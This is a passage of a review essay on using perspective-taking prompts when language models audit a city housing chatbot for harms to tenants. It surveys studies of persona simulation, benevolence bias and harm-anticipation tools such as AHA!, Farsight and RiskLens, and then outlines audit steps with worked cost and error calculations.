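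Demographic details can help a model predict people's judgments when it has learned from many people's labels how different groups tend to judge. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, trained a model on combinations of traits such as age, education and political views. Its F1 score for predicting individual annotators' hate-speech labels was 0.725, compared with 0.608 for the better of two models without these details. But that model had to learn a separate pattern for each of more than 2,000 annotators, many of whom had supplied few labels, so some of the gap may come from the model's design.

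Cai and Zafarani made a cleaner comparison by training the same small language models with and without demographic details. The details raised AUC by about half a percentage point for hateful comments and by 2.4 to 7.5 points for offensive ones. In a separate analysis of 1,400 ways to split a hate-speech dataset, the details tended to help most when annotators had largely agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. Cai and Zafarani recommend using demographics selectively, mainly when the text leaves the model uncertain. In the housing audit, a list of the tenant's traits would therefore be a poor substitute for labels from tenants, and even with labels, the traits would matter mostly in disputed cases.

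### When a model estimates a group's view better than people do

Amin and colleagues argue that many of these studies set models an unnecessarily hard task. Predicting one person's answer, or reproducing the full spread of a group's answers, is harder than estimating the group's average. They tested the easier task on the 120 comments that Duan and colleagues had used with human guessers, and recruited another 97 non-binary participants. The models read definitions of toxicity and estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would call each comment toxic.

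For all three groups, a single estimate from a GPT model had a lower error than a single person's estimate. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. The researchers explain the advantage with a version of the error formula that allows for shared mistakes:

mean squared error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V ÷ k

Here μ is the bias, V is the variance of a single estimate, γ is the correlation between different estimators' errors, and k is the number of estimates. Collecting more estimates shrinks only the last term. A model gives nearly the same percentage every time, while one woman's yes or no is unbiased but varies a lot. The model therefore has the lower error if its bias is small enough.

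"As accurate as five people" is an easy standard to meet, as the earlier example of the tenants shows. Suppose again that 60% of tenants would find the chatbot's answer hard to use, and that a model's estimates average 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points. One estimate has a mean squared error of 0.20² + 0.05², or 0.0425. A sample of five randomly chosen tenants has an error of 0.24 ÷ 5, or 0.048, so the model is more accurate even though its average is 20 points too low. A sample of seven has an error of 0.034, which the model could not match even if a million of its estimates were averaged, because its bias alone contributes 0.04.

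The second part of the argument is that human outsiders do badly because their mistakes reinforce each other. An outsider may know an unrepresentative part of the group and may also interpret those people's views through personal norms. Amin and colleagues propose that a person's identity causes both mistakes and so tends to push them in the same direction, while a model's mistakes come from different stages of training and may partly cancel. If two mistakes each lower the estimate by 10 points, the total bias is 20 points, and its square is 0.04, twice the 0.02 they would contribute if they did not reinforce each other. In line with this, women's estimates of men's views were much less accurate than men's, whereas one model's error stayed fairly stable across the two groups. The researchers could not measure the two kinds of mistake separately, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

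They expect models to do better than people when the group is broad or varied, the budget for human answers is small, or the only people available are outsiders. People are likely to remain better for small or closely knit groups. People were significantly better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. In a separate collection of chatbot conversations, the error of all 16 models rose as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated Black or Latino women. But many models did no worse on Generation Z men with little education than on Generation Z as a whole. Still, recent immigrants who receive housing benefit and read little English are a small group, and a model may have seen little of their writing.

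Reasoning sometimes made the estimates worse. The models' reasoning traces suggest that they drifted from estimating what people would say to applying the definition of toxicity themselves. An auditor could make the same mistake by judging whether a tenant ought to understand the answer instead of estimating how many tenants do. Whether models or people did better also depended on the choice of model.

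These results support asking models to estimate a percentage, since the models did not play a member of the group. Amin and colleagues cite work by Meister and colleagues (2025) in which models described the spread of opinion in a group more accurately than they reproduced it through role-play. For the housing chatbot, "What share of tenants would miss this deadline?" may therefore work better than an imagine-self prompt. But whether a tenant misses a deadline is a matter of fact, not of opinion like toxicity, and the study did not test whether models can estimate how often people misunderstand a text.

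### Simulated people who behave too well

The training that turns a model into a helpful assistant may add bias. Amin and colleagues found that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an average bias of 0.9 percentage points before this training and 9.8 points after it. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a related distortion across 406 questions from social surveys and a study of decisions under risk. Models answered as real respondents with given demographic profiles, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the respondents' own.

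All 23 models in the results table leaned towards socially approved answers, and 22 leaned towards avoiding harm, but the lean was small. On both kinds of question, the models' average "win rate" was about 0.57, where 0.5 means that a model is equally likely to be more or less benevolent than the human respondent. Other kinds of benevolence, such as a charitable view of people's motives, showed smaller or less consistent shifts.

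The researchers then gave three models personas rewritten to be antisocial, selfish and tolerant of harm. Such people should score well below the human average for benevolence. But on questions about social approval, helping others and avoiding harm, the models' average scores never fell below the human average, and the malicious persona sometimes raised them slightly. The models could not convincingly play people who care less than average about others or about what others think of them.

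A bias towards socially approved answers could hide harms that depend on ordinary human failings. A simulated tenant may read all 200 words of the message, ask a question if anything is unclear and send in the form the next day. Real tenants put off reading official messages, or hide a second job because they fear losing their flat. The survey questions did not cover such habits, so this is an inference from that bias.

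The bias could also hide harms that other people cause. Suppose the chatbot tells anyone who types in a tenant's name and address whether she has reported a new job. A hostile former partner could use that to threaten her, and an audit that considers only well-meaning users may miss this risk. Asking directly how somebody could abuse the chatbot might solve the problem, because a model can describe malice without being able to imitate it. But an exaggerated aversion to harm might also produce false alarms, by making a simulated tenant object to answers that real tenants find acceptable.

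In three models, the bias was smaller when the prompt asked the model to predict what a person would choose than when it asked the model to play that person, which also favours asking about tenants in the third person. Turning on reasoning reduced the bias in all three models that Li and colleagues tested this way, in contrast to its effect on toxicity estimates. These two results on reasoning don't settle whether it would help an auditor.

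Li and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no retraining. The model answers each question twice, with and without the persona, and the correction adjusts the probability of each possible answer a:

P*(a) ∝ P(a | persona) ÷ P(a | no persona)^α

The sign ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 100%. An α of 0 changes nothing, and an α of 1 removes all of the preference the model shows without a persona. Suppose the model puts the chance of putting off reading the message at 20% when simulating the tenant and at 10% without a persona. The tenant's figure rises to 43% with α at 0.5 and to 69% with α at 1.

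In the researchers' tests, an α of about 0.5 brought the averages close to the human ones, while an α of 1 sometimes overshot. Because the results depend so much on α, the city would need answers from real tenants to set it. The method also needs the model's answer probabilities, which not every provider offers. Correcting the average does not prove that the model can imitate the people it could not imitate before.

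### What lived experience supplies

Surveys cannot show what a simulated person leaves out of a longer conversation. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) had 19 researchers repeat interviews from their own studies, this time with GPT-4 Turbo answering as the participant. Many were surprised at first by how plausible the answers were. One who had studied care homes recognised older residents' complaints about having little say in their daily routines. Differences from the original interviews emerged after several more questions.

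Real participants described particular incidents, such as a ride-hailing driver whose car broke down on a Saturday evening, while the model referred vaguely to an "unsafe neighborhood". Participants also contradicted the interviewer. When one researcher assumed that apps gave drivers too little information, some drivers told her they had all they needed. The model tended to accept whatever a question implied. An auditor that asks a simulated tenant what was confusing about an answer may therefore get a list of problems even if the answer was clear.

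People disclosed some facts only after trust had developed. Occupational therapists first gave the recommended answer, that they try not to separate people with dementia from other residents, but on the fourth day they admitted that they often had to. The model kept to the recommended kind of answer, which fits the bias towards social approval. It also mixed up whose experience it was describing. When it played a worker subject to management software, it listed benefits that managers believe in but workers do not necessarily see. A simulated tenant might likewise praise the chatbot's long answer as thorough, when that is the city's view rather than the tenant's.

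These impressions come from researchers who knew they were talking to a model, and most were sceptical beforehand. They used one model, now old, with simple personas. A blind comparison of transcripts would be better evidence. Still, the therapists' admission and the drivers' objections are specific examples of information that people provided and the researchers did not expect to get from a model.

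Models can mention the person harmed without a special prompt. In *A Matter of Perspective(s)*, Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues (2025) collected 101 descriptions of possible subtle sexism from online forums and asked people and four models whether each was sexist and why. The table shows how often certain features appeared in the answers from people and the three newer models.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
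|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned consequences for the victim | 15% | 84% | 82% | 95% |
| Mentioned the accused person's intentions or background | 28% | 34% | 43% | 41% |
| Referred to the writer's own views or experience | 14% | 11% | 2% | 4% |
| Concluded "not sexist" | 38% | 9% | 12% | 9% |

If an auditor already considers the victim in more than four out of five answers, a perspective-taking prompt has little room to make it do so more often. This favors neutral prompts, though a question about sexism itself suggests a victim. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because the respondents were members of the general public rather than people who had suffered the incidents, and many wrote only a line or two. The researchers discarded 209 of the respondents' 516 answers as incomplete or meaningless.

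An answer can also mention a victim without drawing on any knowledge of what happened to her. People sometimes supported their answers with things they had heard or lived through. Self-references in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 output were mostly statements that the model had no opinions or feelings, while output from the older GPT-3 included a claim to be a mother of three daughters. The newer models' viewpoints also varied less across repeated judgments of a scenario than people's viewpoints varied from person to person. This consistency is useful if the viewpoint is the right one, but it gives an audit fewer chances to find something unexpected.

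*Prompt Engineering for Hermeneutical Justice in LLMs* (Sankara Subramanian Lakshmi, 2025) reports a pilot in which seven young adults with ADHD rated GPT-4o's answers to questions about the condition. Some noticed that the answers overlooked their type of ADHD or blamed the individual instead of schools and other institutions. Prompting the model to answer as a slow, thoughtful person seemed to help, but this persona did not have ADHD, and seven people are too few to compare prompts.

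### An average view and an unusual harm

Estimating what a group thinks is a different task from finding a harm that only some of its members know about. Suppose 2% of tenants work irregular hours and lose money because the form asks for a fixed monthly income. A model might correctly estimate that 98% of tenants would call the chatbot's answer acceptable. That estimate would be perfect by Amin and colleagues' standard, but the city still wouldn't know who the other 2% are or what happens to them.

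A small panel of real tenants could easily miss the problem as well. The chance that a random sample of n tenants includes at least one of those affected is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 18% for ten tenants and about 50% for 35. The city would need 114 to reach 90%. Simulated tenants are no more likely to reveal the problem unless the model brings it up often enough. If it does so in one run out of 1,000, then 100 runs have only about a 10% chance of finding it, and if it never does, extra runs are useless.

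A model has one advantage over a random tenant because it may have read what advice centres and tenants' forums say about irregular incomes. Asking it directly about rare problems takes little effort and might turn up this one. But if the city changed its form last month, perhaps nobody has written about the consequences yet. A tenant with a steady salary would not know about them either, even though she belongs to the right group. The people whose payments went wrong do know, and the city can identify them from its records.

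## Studies of tools that help developers foresee harm

Before the housing chatbot goes live, the city has no record of missed payments and no tenants who have used it, so somebody has to predict what could go wrong. This is the first of the three jobs a perspective-taking prompt might do. Since 2023, several research teams have built tools that use language models to help developers with it. The best-tested tools produce longer lists of possible harms, but nobody evaluating them checked whether those harms occurred or measured how much taking the affected person's standpoint contributed.

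### Why developers miss harms

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began asking researchers to describe how their work might do harm. For *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020), Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford read the statements in 35 accepted papers. Some researchers treated "harm" as anything that hindered use of the technology, and overlooked the people it might hurt. Others left the responsibility to the engineers who would later apply the method, or suggested that theoretical work was exempt. According to one statement, a failure of the method would confuse engineers but have no negative consequences for society.

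Boyarskaya and colleagues described developers' trouble foreseeing harm as a "failure of imagination", the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's phrase for picturing the future too simply. They suspected that checklists could make it worse by fixing in advance which harms people look for. They wanted developers to think about more of the people affected, including those who neither build nor use a system, such as a lecturer whom students rate online.

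This diagnosis was a conjecture, and a simpler explanation for at least some missed harms is that developers never stop to think about them. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *FARSIGHT*, interviewed ten Google employees who write prompts for AI applications. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing prompts, and one engineer reported using compliance checklists only when required. If that is the problem, a neutral question might remind developers to consider harms just as effectively as asking them to imagine a tenant.

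### Filling a grid with imagined harms

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool of the same name, short for Anticipating Harms of AI, that breaks the task of foreseeing harm into small steps. The user writes a short description of a planned system, and GPT-3 suggests people and organisations it might affect. These form the rows of a grid, and the columns are ways the system could fail, such as wrongly rejecting a qualified job applicant. For each cell, the tool writes a scenario in which the reader imagines being the person in that row, and the text breaks off after "you may be harmed because". Crowd workers or a language model then complete the sentence.

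The team tried this on five imaginary systems that make yes-or-no decisions. Three crowd workers and three runs of GPT-3 completed each scenario, giving 4,113 answers. The team judged only 7% of them not meaningful. Nearly two thirds of those came from people, even though the team had already rejected and replaced about 40% of the crowd's work. A meaningful answer had to make sense, describe a harm and be relevant to the system, but the harm did not have to be likely.

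The researchers then sorted the answers into more than 50 types of harm. The table shows the average number of types they found for each affected party.

| Imaginary system | Crowd workers | GPT-3 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic emails at work | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| Moderating online posts | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| Diagnosing disease | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Hiring | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| Approving loans | 9 | 10 | 14 |

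GPT-3 produced about as many types of harm as the crowd, and combining their answers gave more than either alone. But the combined figures in the last column are based on six answers per scenario, and the others on three. Six answers from GPT-3 alone would also have included more types than three, and the study did not report how they compare with the combined set. The content of the answers differed somewhat, with GPT-3 writing more about poor service and lost opportunities, and the crowd more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and the demeaning treatment of groups.

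The harms that AHA! finds also depend on the columns. For the post-moderation system, failing to catch toxic posts led to more answers about how groups are portrayed, and wrongly flagging harmless posts led to more about lost resources or opportunities. When the unfinished sentence mentioned financial strain, more of the answers were about money. The chatbot's answer to the tenant was correct, so it fits none of the team's columns. AHA! would probably have identified the tenant's missed deadline only if somebody had added a column for correct answers that people cannot use, and anyone who thought of that column would already have found much of the harm. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that their tool looks for faulty behaviour and that systems can also do harm when they work as intended.

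*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) kept the grid but replaced the failures with five types of bias, such as training data that leave out part of the population. Combining these with four affected parties in each of two fields, disease diagnosis and hiring, gave 40 combinations, which ChatGPT-4 turned into short scenarios addressed to "you". After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, 251 students each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms per question from a published list. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions for every scenario.

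For patients, respondents chose damage to health and well-being more often than any other harm under every type of bias, except for one tie with lost opportunities. Between 47% and 80% chose it. For job applicants, the most common choice was usually a lost opportunity. The mix of harms differed between types of bias at the 5% significance level for only one of the eight pairings of field and affected party, marginalised groups of patients. Four more pairings met a looser 10% threshold that the researchers used for exploration.

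ECHO is better suited to organising known harms than to discovering new ones, because respondents could only choose from the list. A student who read about the tenant could have ticked "service or benefit loss", but the city would not have learned about the form or the 28 days from that answer. Some respondents also ticked violence in scenarios that contained none. Since the team pooled the students' answers with ChatGPT-4's, the results do not show whether the model's answers included any harms that the students missed.

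### Showing developers harms while they write prompts

Farsight is a plug-in for the software in which developers write and test prompts. Each time a developer runs a prompt, it measures how similar the prompt is to more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and displays a warning sign that is more prominent when the similarity is greater. Clicking the sign opens the most relevant reports, along with a language model's suggestions of possible uses and harms of the application. The developer can then open a tree diagram, generated by the model, that branches from the application to its uses, from each use to the people affected, and from each of them to possible harms. The developer can edit, delete or add branches at any point. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the tree.

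Wang and colleagues tested both versions with 42 Google employees. The participants first listed possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then examined a system that detects toxic text, using either one of the two versions or a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions for anticipating harm with a published list of harm types. Fourteen people used each tool. Finally, the participants listed possible harms of an article summariser, again without help.

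| Tool used in the middle task | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.4 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.0 |
| Written guide | −0.1 |

Practice alone doesn't explain the gains, because the people with the written guide had practised too. The paper's discussion describes full Farsight as more effective than Lite on every measure, but these figures don't support that. The tree, where developers consider affected people one by one, may instead have changed the kind of harm they thought of. After using it, more participants considered people whom a system affects only indirectly, and harms that follow from other harms, such as the tenant's rent arrears, which follow from her stopped payments. One participant reported moving from protecting the AI company to thinking about end users.

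In a second comparison, 28 of the participants used both the written guide and one version of Farsight, and they listed about four more harms with Farsight. Some of that difference arose because they could accept the model's suggestions instead of writing their own.

Seven raters, four of them authors of the paper, scored the 989 harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which tool had produced them. The scores did not differ significantly between tools, and Wang and colleagues concluded that quality had stayed the same. However, the raters' average agreement was only slightly better than chance, at 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, three raters scored the likelihood that a wrong summary would damage a journalist's reputation as 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real change in quality.

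### Coaching developers to retell a user's experience

Several people in the Farsight study found it especially hard to take someone else's perspective. Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman (2026), in *PerspectiveCoach*, built a chatbot to train developers in this skill. The developer takes the other person's perspective, and the model only comments on how well the developer does it.

Eighteen front-end developers read a real post about the online harassment and objectification of Muslim women during Eid in 2021. Over five rounds, they retold the experience in their own words. A GPT-4-based coach had instructions to discourage copying, suggest improvements and point out any blame or moral judgment the developer had added.

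The paper calls this a controlled study, but all 18 developers used the coach, so there was no comparison group. The first measure was the developers' own opinion of the coach. They rated statements such as that it had helped them consider other perspectives, and the average ratings ranged from 4.58 to 4.74 out of 5. Olson and colleagues warn that the recruitment platform ties payment to approval of the work, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

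The second measure was how closely each retelling matched the original post. On the metric that best captures meaning, average similarity rose by 6% from the first attempt to the best one. This is weak evidence of learning, because the best of several attempts cannot be worse than the first. From the first attempt to the last, average similarity fell by 11%. The researchers explain that it fell because the conversation moved on to the developer's own role and possible technical fixes once the coach considered a retelling good enough.

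For comparison, four pairs of people from a software research group described bad experiences with software and retold each other's. Their first retellings were closer to the originals than the developers' were, but they were retelling different stories, and to a partner in person or on a video call. One participant asked for changes to a retelling that had scored above the median on all four similarity measures. A real partner can notice a problem in a retelling that looks faithful, but the person who wrote the post about Eid had no chance to do so.

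The larger problem for an audit is that the post described the harm, so the developers, like the participants in the donation experiments, didn't have to discover it. The study measured how developers felt about the exercise and how faithfully they restated a known harm, but not whether they would find a new one or design anything differently.

### Starting from harms that have happened

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares a planned product with 2,034 entries in AIAAIC, a public collection of AI failures and controversies. GPT-4o classifies the product and every incident along eight dimensions, such as the technology, the field of use and the intended users. A ranking model then picks five incidents based on matching categories and similar wording. Only after this step does a language model write an imagined scenario of how something similar could happen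 with the new product.

A match can be useful even when the two products have little in common. The tool matched a digital wallet with an incident in which users of the companion service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. For the housing chatbot, a helpful match might be another incident in the collection, in which the company naviHealth used AI to deny insurance cover for care that patients reportedly still needed.

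Tang and colleagues compared these recommendations with ones based only on similar wording. GPT-4o chose the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 pairs (86%), and in 128 of 150 pairs (85%) for products from the following 20 months. But the team had trained the ranking model on relevance scores from GPT-4o, so the result partly shows that the ranking model had learned to match GPT-4o's judgments. One of the researchers judged 50 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o's choice in 86% of them, which is somewhat reassuring. In a separate test, 21 people rated their own plans for assessing risk more highly after using RiskLens, but the test had no control condition, as the team acknowledges.

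These comparisons tested which past incident seemed more relevant to a product. They didn't test whether the product later caused similar harm, so they don't show whether generated harms match harms that occur. The studies of AHA!, Farsight and ECHO didn't check the suggested harms against later events either.

Researchers could test a tool directly by giving it a product's description from before a recorded incident and checking whether its suggestions include the harm that occurred. They would have to use incidents from after the model's training data ends, because the model might remember earlier ones. Tang and colleagues have already divided their products and incidents by date, which is much of the preparation for such a test.

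Even this test would show only what share of recorded harms a tool foresees, not how many of its other suggestions are wrong, because harms can go unrecorded. A journalist may report that an algorithm denied care to patients, but is unlikely to report that one tenant missed a form. A tool that starts from incidents will therefore tend to miss the kinds of harm that go unreported. Its advantage is that each incident shows that a kind of failure can happen, so the reviewer only has to decide whether it could happen with the new product.

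### The cost of checking suggestions

For an audit with limited staff, the useful measure is how many real, previously unlisted harms it finds per hour of review, which none of these studies reports. They measured the number of harms or types of harm, whether suggestions were plausible, or whether developers said their thinking had changed. A tool can do well on all of these measures and still waste most of a reviewer's time.

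AHA!'s 4,113 answers average about 820 for each imaginary system. Reading one system's answers at half a minute each would take almost seven hours, not including any investigation. Buçinca and colleagues showed the results to nine specialists in responsible AI, and all nine found sensible harms that they believed they would not have thought of. One, for example, had forgotten the stress on human content moderators. But one specialist warned that with so many harms, the actual work becomes filtering them. The researchers also warn that their tool may replace the task of thinking up harms with the demanding task of reviewing them.

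Suppose the city can choose between a long and a short list of possible harms. Suppose also that reading each suggestion takes half a minute and investigating a promising one takes half an hour.

| | Long list | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 800 | 80 |
| Worth investigating | 40 | 10 |
| Real and previously unlisted | 4 | 2 |
| Hours of review | 26.7 | 5.7 |
| Real harms found per hour | 0.15 | 0.35 |

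The long list yields twice as many real harms, so it would be the better choice if the city counted only harms, but the short list yields more than twice as many per hour. The two extra harms on the long list take about ten and a half hours each to find. That time is well spent if one of them would have made tenants lose their homes, but not if both are minor. A perspective-taking prompt that makes a list longer should also be judged by whether the extra harms it finds justify the extra hours.

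Reviewers also get tired. One participant in the Farsight study suggested that people have an "empathy quota", so worrying about harms they cannot fix may displace more useful work. Another felt anxious after learning about possible misuses they could not stop. Wang and colleagues compare this with alarm fatigue in hospitals, where staff begin to ignore alarms because too many need no action. Reviewers could similarly miss a real harm that appears 640th on a list.

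Long lists can be persuasive even when nobody has checked them. One of the AHA! interviewees imagined showing an executive 700 possible legal problems to get a bigger budget. That might be a good use of the tool if the problems are real, but the number alone is weak evidence of how serious the product's problems are.

### Whose view the list represents

A model could sort the list by severity to save time, but somebody has to decide what counts as severe. When the AHA! interviews raised this idea, one specialist asked whose values the scores would reflect. The same question applies to the lists themselves. Critics object that tools like these assume a view from nowhere, as if it made no difference who listed the harms. Buçinca and colleagues expect some critics to accuse them of "algorithmic formalism", which roughly means treating an ethical question as a procedure to run.

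A tool reflects the people who make it. AHA!'s crowd workers all came from North America, and ECHO's respondents were students at two European universities. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Farsight may reflect the biases of its language model and of the people who wrote its prompts. One participant in the study realised they had been thinking only as an American and had not considered that a government might use the application to monitor people's phones.

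This objection may still apply to a perspective-taking prompt. The prompt states whose view it takes, but the model supplies the tenant's thoughts, and earlier comparisons with real people showed that such thoughts can reflect an outsider's view. Olson and colleagues quote the design researcher Tomasz Hollanek, who wants tools to help developers reflect on who they are "instead of pretending they are [the user]". They also cite Lisa Nakamura and Lisa Messeri, who argue that technology for building empathy can make privileged people feel virtuous while the people they empathise with remain far from any decisions.

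An imagined tenant may still be better than none while a system exists only on paper, provided that imagining her leads the city to invite real tenants. These studies did not measure whether it does, or whether it makes the city feel that it has already heard from tenants. Olson and colleagues want future versions of their coach to let the people behind the stories edit or withdraw them, which would give those people at least some control.

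### What the standpoint adds

No study in this group isolates the effect of the standpoint from that of the rest of the tool. ECHO's scenarios all address the reader as "you", so there is no version without a standpoint. The developers who used PerspectiveCoach had no comparison group. Farsight names affected people but does not prompt the model to imagine being them. The written guide in the same study also included questions about the people affected and what they value. RiskLens was built around similarities between products and incidents, and its tests did not vary the standpoint.

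AHA! comes closest to testing perspective-taking prompts, in a footnote. While designing the scenarios, Buçinca and colleagues tried both "imagine you are" an affected person and "imagine Joey is" one, and crowd workers seemed to engage more deeply with the first. This is an informal impression reported without figures, and it concerns people rather than GPT-3. Both wordings also ask for perspective-taking, so the comparison doesn't show whether perspective-taking works better than a neutral question.

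The grid would make a proper comparison fairly easy. Researchers could keep the affected people, failures, background facts and number of answers per cell the same. Half the prompts would ask how a tenant might be harmed, and half would ask what would happen to "you", the tenant. Reviewers would then check which of the suggested harms were real, without knowing which wording had produced them. Buçinca and colleagues said they chose "you" partly because people find empathy tiring and tend to avoid it, which may not be true of a language model.

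## How to build an audit that uses perspective-taking prompts

Nobody has tested a complete audit of this kind, so any procedure has to combine steps backed by different amounts of evidence. The table lists seven steps the city could follow for its housing chatbot. "Tested" means researchers have examined the idea behind the step in an experiment on models or people, usually with a different task. "Reasoned" means the step follows from arithmetic or a known weakness, but researchers haven't studied it.

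| Step | Tested or reasoned? |
|---|---|
| Run the neutral and perspective-taking prompts on the same cases, with the same facts | Tested. Persona studies that compared prompts this way found that the wording alone can change verdicts. |
| Run a control prompt of equal length with an irrelevant standpoint | Reasoned. |
| Include cases known to be harmless | Tested. Mazaheri and Mazaheri needed correct solutions as well as faulty ones to tell leniency from skill. |
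| Add opposed standpoints, including people who would lose from a restriction | Reasoned, although contrasting two groups helped human guessers. |
| Require each flag to name a mechanism and evidence in the case | Reasoned. |
| Have a second pass judge severity and numbers without the narrative | Partly tested. Emotional wording changes severity ratings, but nobody has checked whether a separate pass corrects the ranking. |
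| Send a sample to affected people | Tested on people, who guessed better after asking than after imagining. |

### Carrying out the steps

The control prompt could ask the auditor to imagine a tram driver who passes the housing office every morning and has no stake in the chatbot's answer, described at the same length as the tenant. If the auditor finds as many harms with this prompt as with the tenant's, and raises the same number of false flags, the tenant's standpoint has added nothing. An odd character might also distract the model, though, which would make the tenant's prompt look better than it is. The city therefore needs a second control, the neutral prompt with the tenant's circumstances added as plain facts. It should keep the perspective-taking prompt only if that prompt does better than both controls.

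Harmless cases are hard to find, because a conversation that led to no complaint may still have harmed someone who hasn't noticed yet. The city could use conversations after which, according to its records, the tenant sent the right form on time and the payments continued. It needs a fair number of them, because an auditor that flags none of 60 harmless cases could still have an underlying false-positive rate of almost 5%.

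Opposed standpoints matter because fixing one harm can cause another. Suppose the audit flags many answers about second jobs, and the city responds by making the chatbot refuse such questions and give a phone number instead. A tenant who works during office hours then gets no answer. An auditor that imagines only the woman who missed her deadline has no reason to consider this tenant.

The city should also decide which tenants to imagine, preferably using its own records of stopped payments, instead of leaving the choice to the model. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) asked 12 OpenAI and Mistral models to brainstorm "diverse user profiles" and collected 10,000 from each. They measured how strongly name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation were associated with class, education, occupation and interests, using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 for no association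 to 1 for the strongest possible. Larger and newer models were not consistently fairer, and some pairs of traits that looked fair separately showed strong bias in combination. A model asked for ten diverse tenants could therefore vary their origins but still give every immigrant the same kind of job.

A useful flag for the tenant's case would be: "The 28-day deadline is in a subordinate clause near the end. A reader with little English may miss it, and the city will then stop her payments." The auditor would also quote the clause so that staff could find it easily. "The tenant may feel overwhelmed" would not qualify, because it doesn't identify what in the answer would cause harm or what would happen next. Asking for an explanation before the verdict can itself change the verdict, so every prompt, including the neutral one, has to use the same format.

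This rule would exclude some real harms. For example, a chat window might close before a blind tenant's screen reader has finished because of a setting that doesn't appear in the transcript. The auditor needs a way to ask staff questions, such as "How long does the window stay open?", without counting them as flags.

In the second pass, another run of the model would receive the mechanism, the likely loss and the number of tenants affected, but no names or stories. Putting cases side by side would not be enough, since models still favoured Rokia when they compared her with a general fund. The audit could use the rating format from a note for researchers applying for EU money. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this method rates the risk to each fundamental right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely,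 widespread, severe and hard to repair the harm is. The method does not turn the ratings into a number, so a lost home is not averaged with lesser harms. But four levels are coarse, and 1,000 and 10,000 overcharged tenants might both be rated "high", so the city should write the actual number next to the rating.

The sample for real tenants should include conversations that no prompt flagged. Without them, the auditor can estimate the audit's precision but not its sensitivity. In the invented audit, the neutral prompt left 895 conversations unflagged, 40 of them harmful, so a random sample of 100 unflagged conversations would contain about four or five harmful ones.

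### What several standpoints add

Each standpoint gives the auditor another chance to find a harm and another chance to raise a false alarm. If each of k standpoints flags a share f of the harmless cases, and they do so independently, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If five standpoints each flag 5% independently, the combined rate is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If the five always agree, the rate stays at 5%, and the other four find nothing the first missed.

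Real personas fall between these extremes. The next table shows results for the same 1,000 conversations if each standpoint alone catches 60% of the harmful ones and flags 5% of the harmless ones. The rows with a correlation of 0.8, which is close to the agreement observed among GPT-OSS's personas, show what happens if all five standpoints share one verdict on 80% of cases and judge the rest independently.

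| Rule for flagging | Agreement | Harmful flagged, of 100 | Harmless flagged, of 900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five | None beyond chance | 99 | 204 | 33% |
| Any of the five | Correlation of 0.8 | 68 | 77 | 47% |
| At least three of five | None beyond chance | 68 | 1 | 98% |
| At least three of five | Correlation of 0.8 | 62 | 36 | 63% |
| Either rule | Perfect | 60 | 45 | 57% |

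Independent standpoints would help a lot under either rule, but most of that benefit disappears when the standpoints have a correlation of 0.8. The "any" rule then finds eight more harms than a single standpoint but flags 32 more harmless cases, and d′ falls slightly, from 1.90 to 1.83. Requiring a majority raises d′ to 2.04, mainly by removing nine false flags.

The city can find out which row applies by running all five prompts on its known harmless cases. If each prompt flags about 5% of the cases and together they flag about 6%, the prompts are nearly redundant. If together they flag close to 20%, they are nearly independent. The city should then repeat the test on harmful cases, because prompts that give the same results on harmless cases could still detect different harms.

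The table, which makes a majority vote look safer, assumes that every standpoint is equally likely to reveal every harm. That assumption fails for the blind tenant's problem with the chat window. Suppose that her standpoint catches it 60% of the time and each of the other four flags it 5% of the time, by accident. The "any" rule then catches it 67% of the time and the majority rule less than 1% of the time. A majority vote therefore discards the harms that only one group experiences, which are the main reason for using several standpoints. It suits harms that any careful reader could recognise. A flag from a single standpoint is better treated as a lead, and city staff can check a sample of those leads to see whether any are real.

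The fair comparison for five standpoints is five runs of the neutral prompt under the same rule.

### When the extra flags stop paying

In the invented audit, the perspective-taking prompt produced 101 more flags than the neutral prompt and found 20 more harms. At ten minutes a flag and $40 an hour, each review costs $6.67, so reviewing the extra flags costs $673, or about $34 for each extra harm found. This is worthwhile if catching a harm is worth more than $34 on average. The cost per extra harm rises quickly as harms get rarer, as the table shows for the same sensitivity and false-positive rates.

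| Harmful conversations per 1,000 | Extra flags | Extra harms found | Review cost per extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 20 | $34 |
| 10 | 91 | 2 | $304 |
| 1 | 90 | 0.2 | $3,003 |

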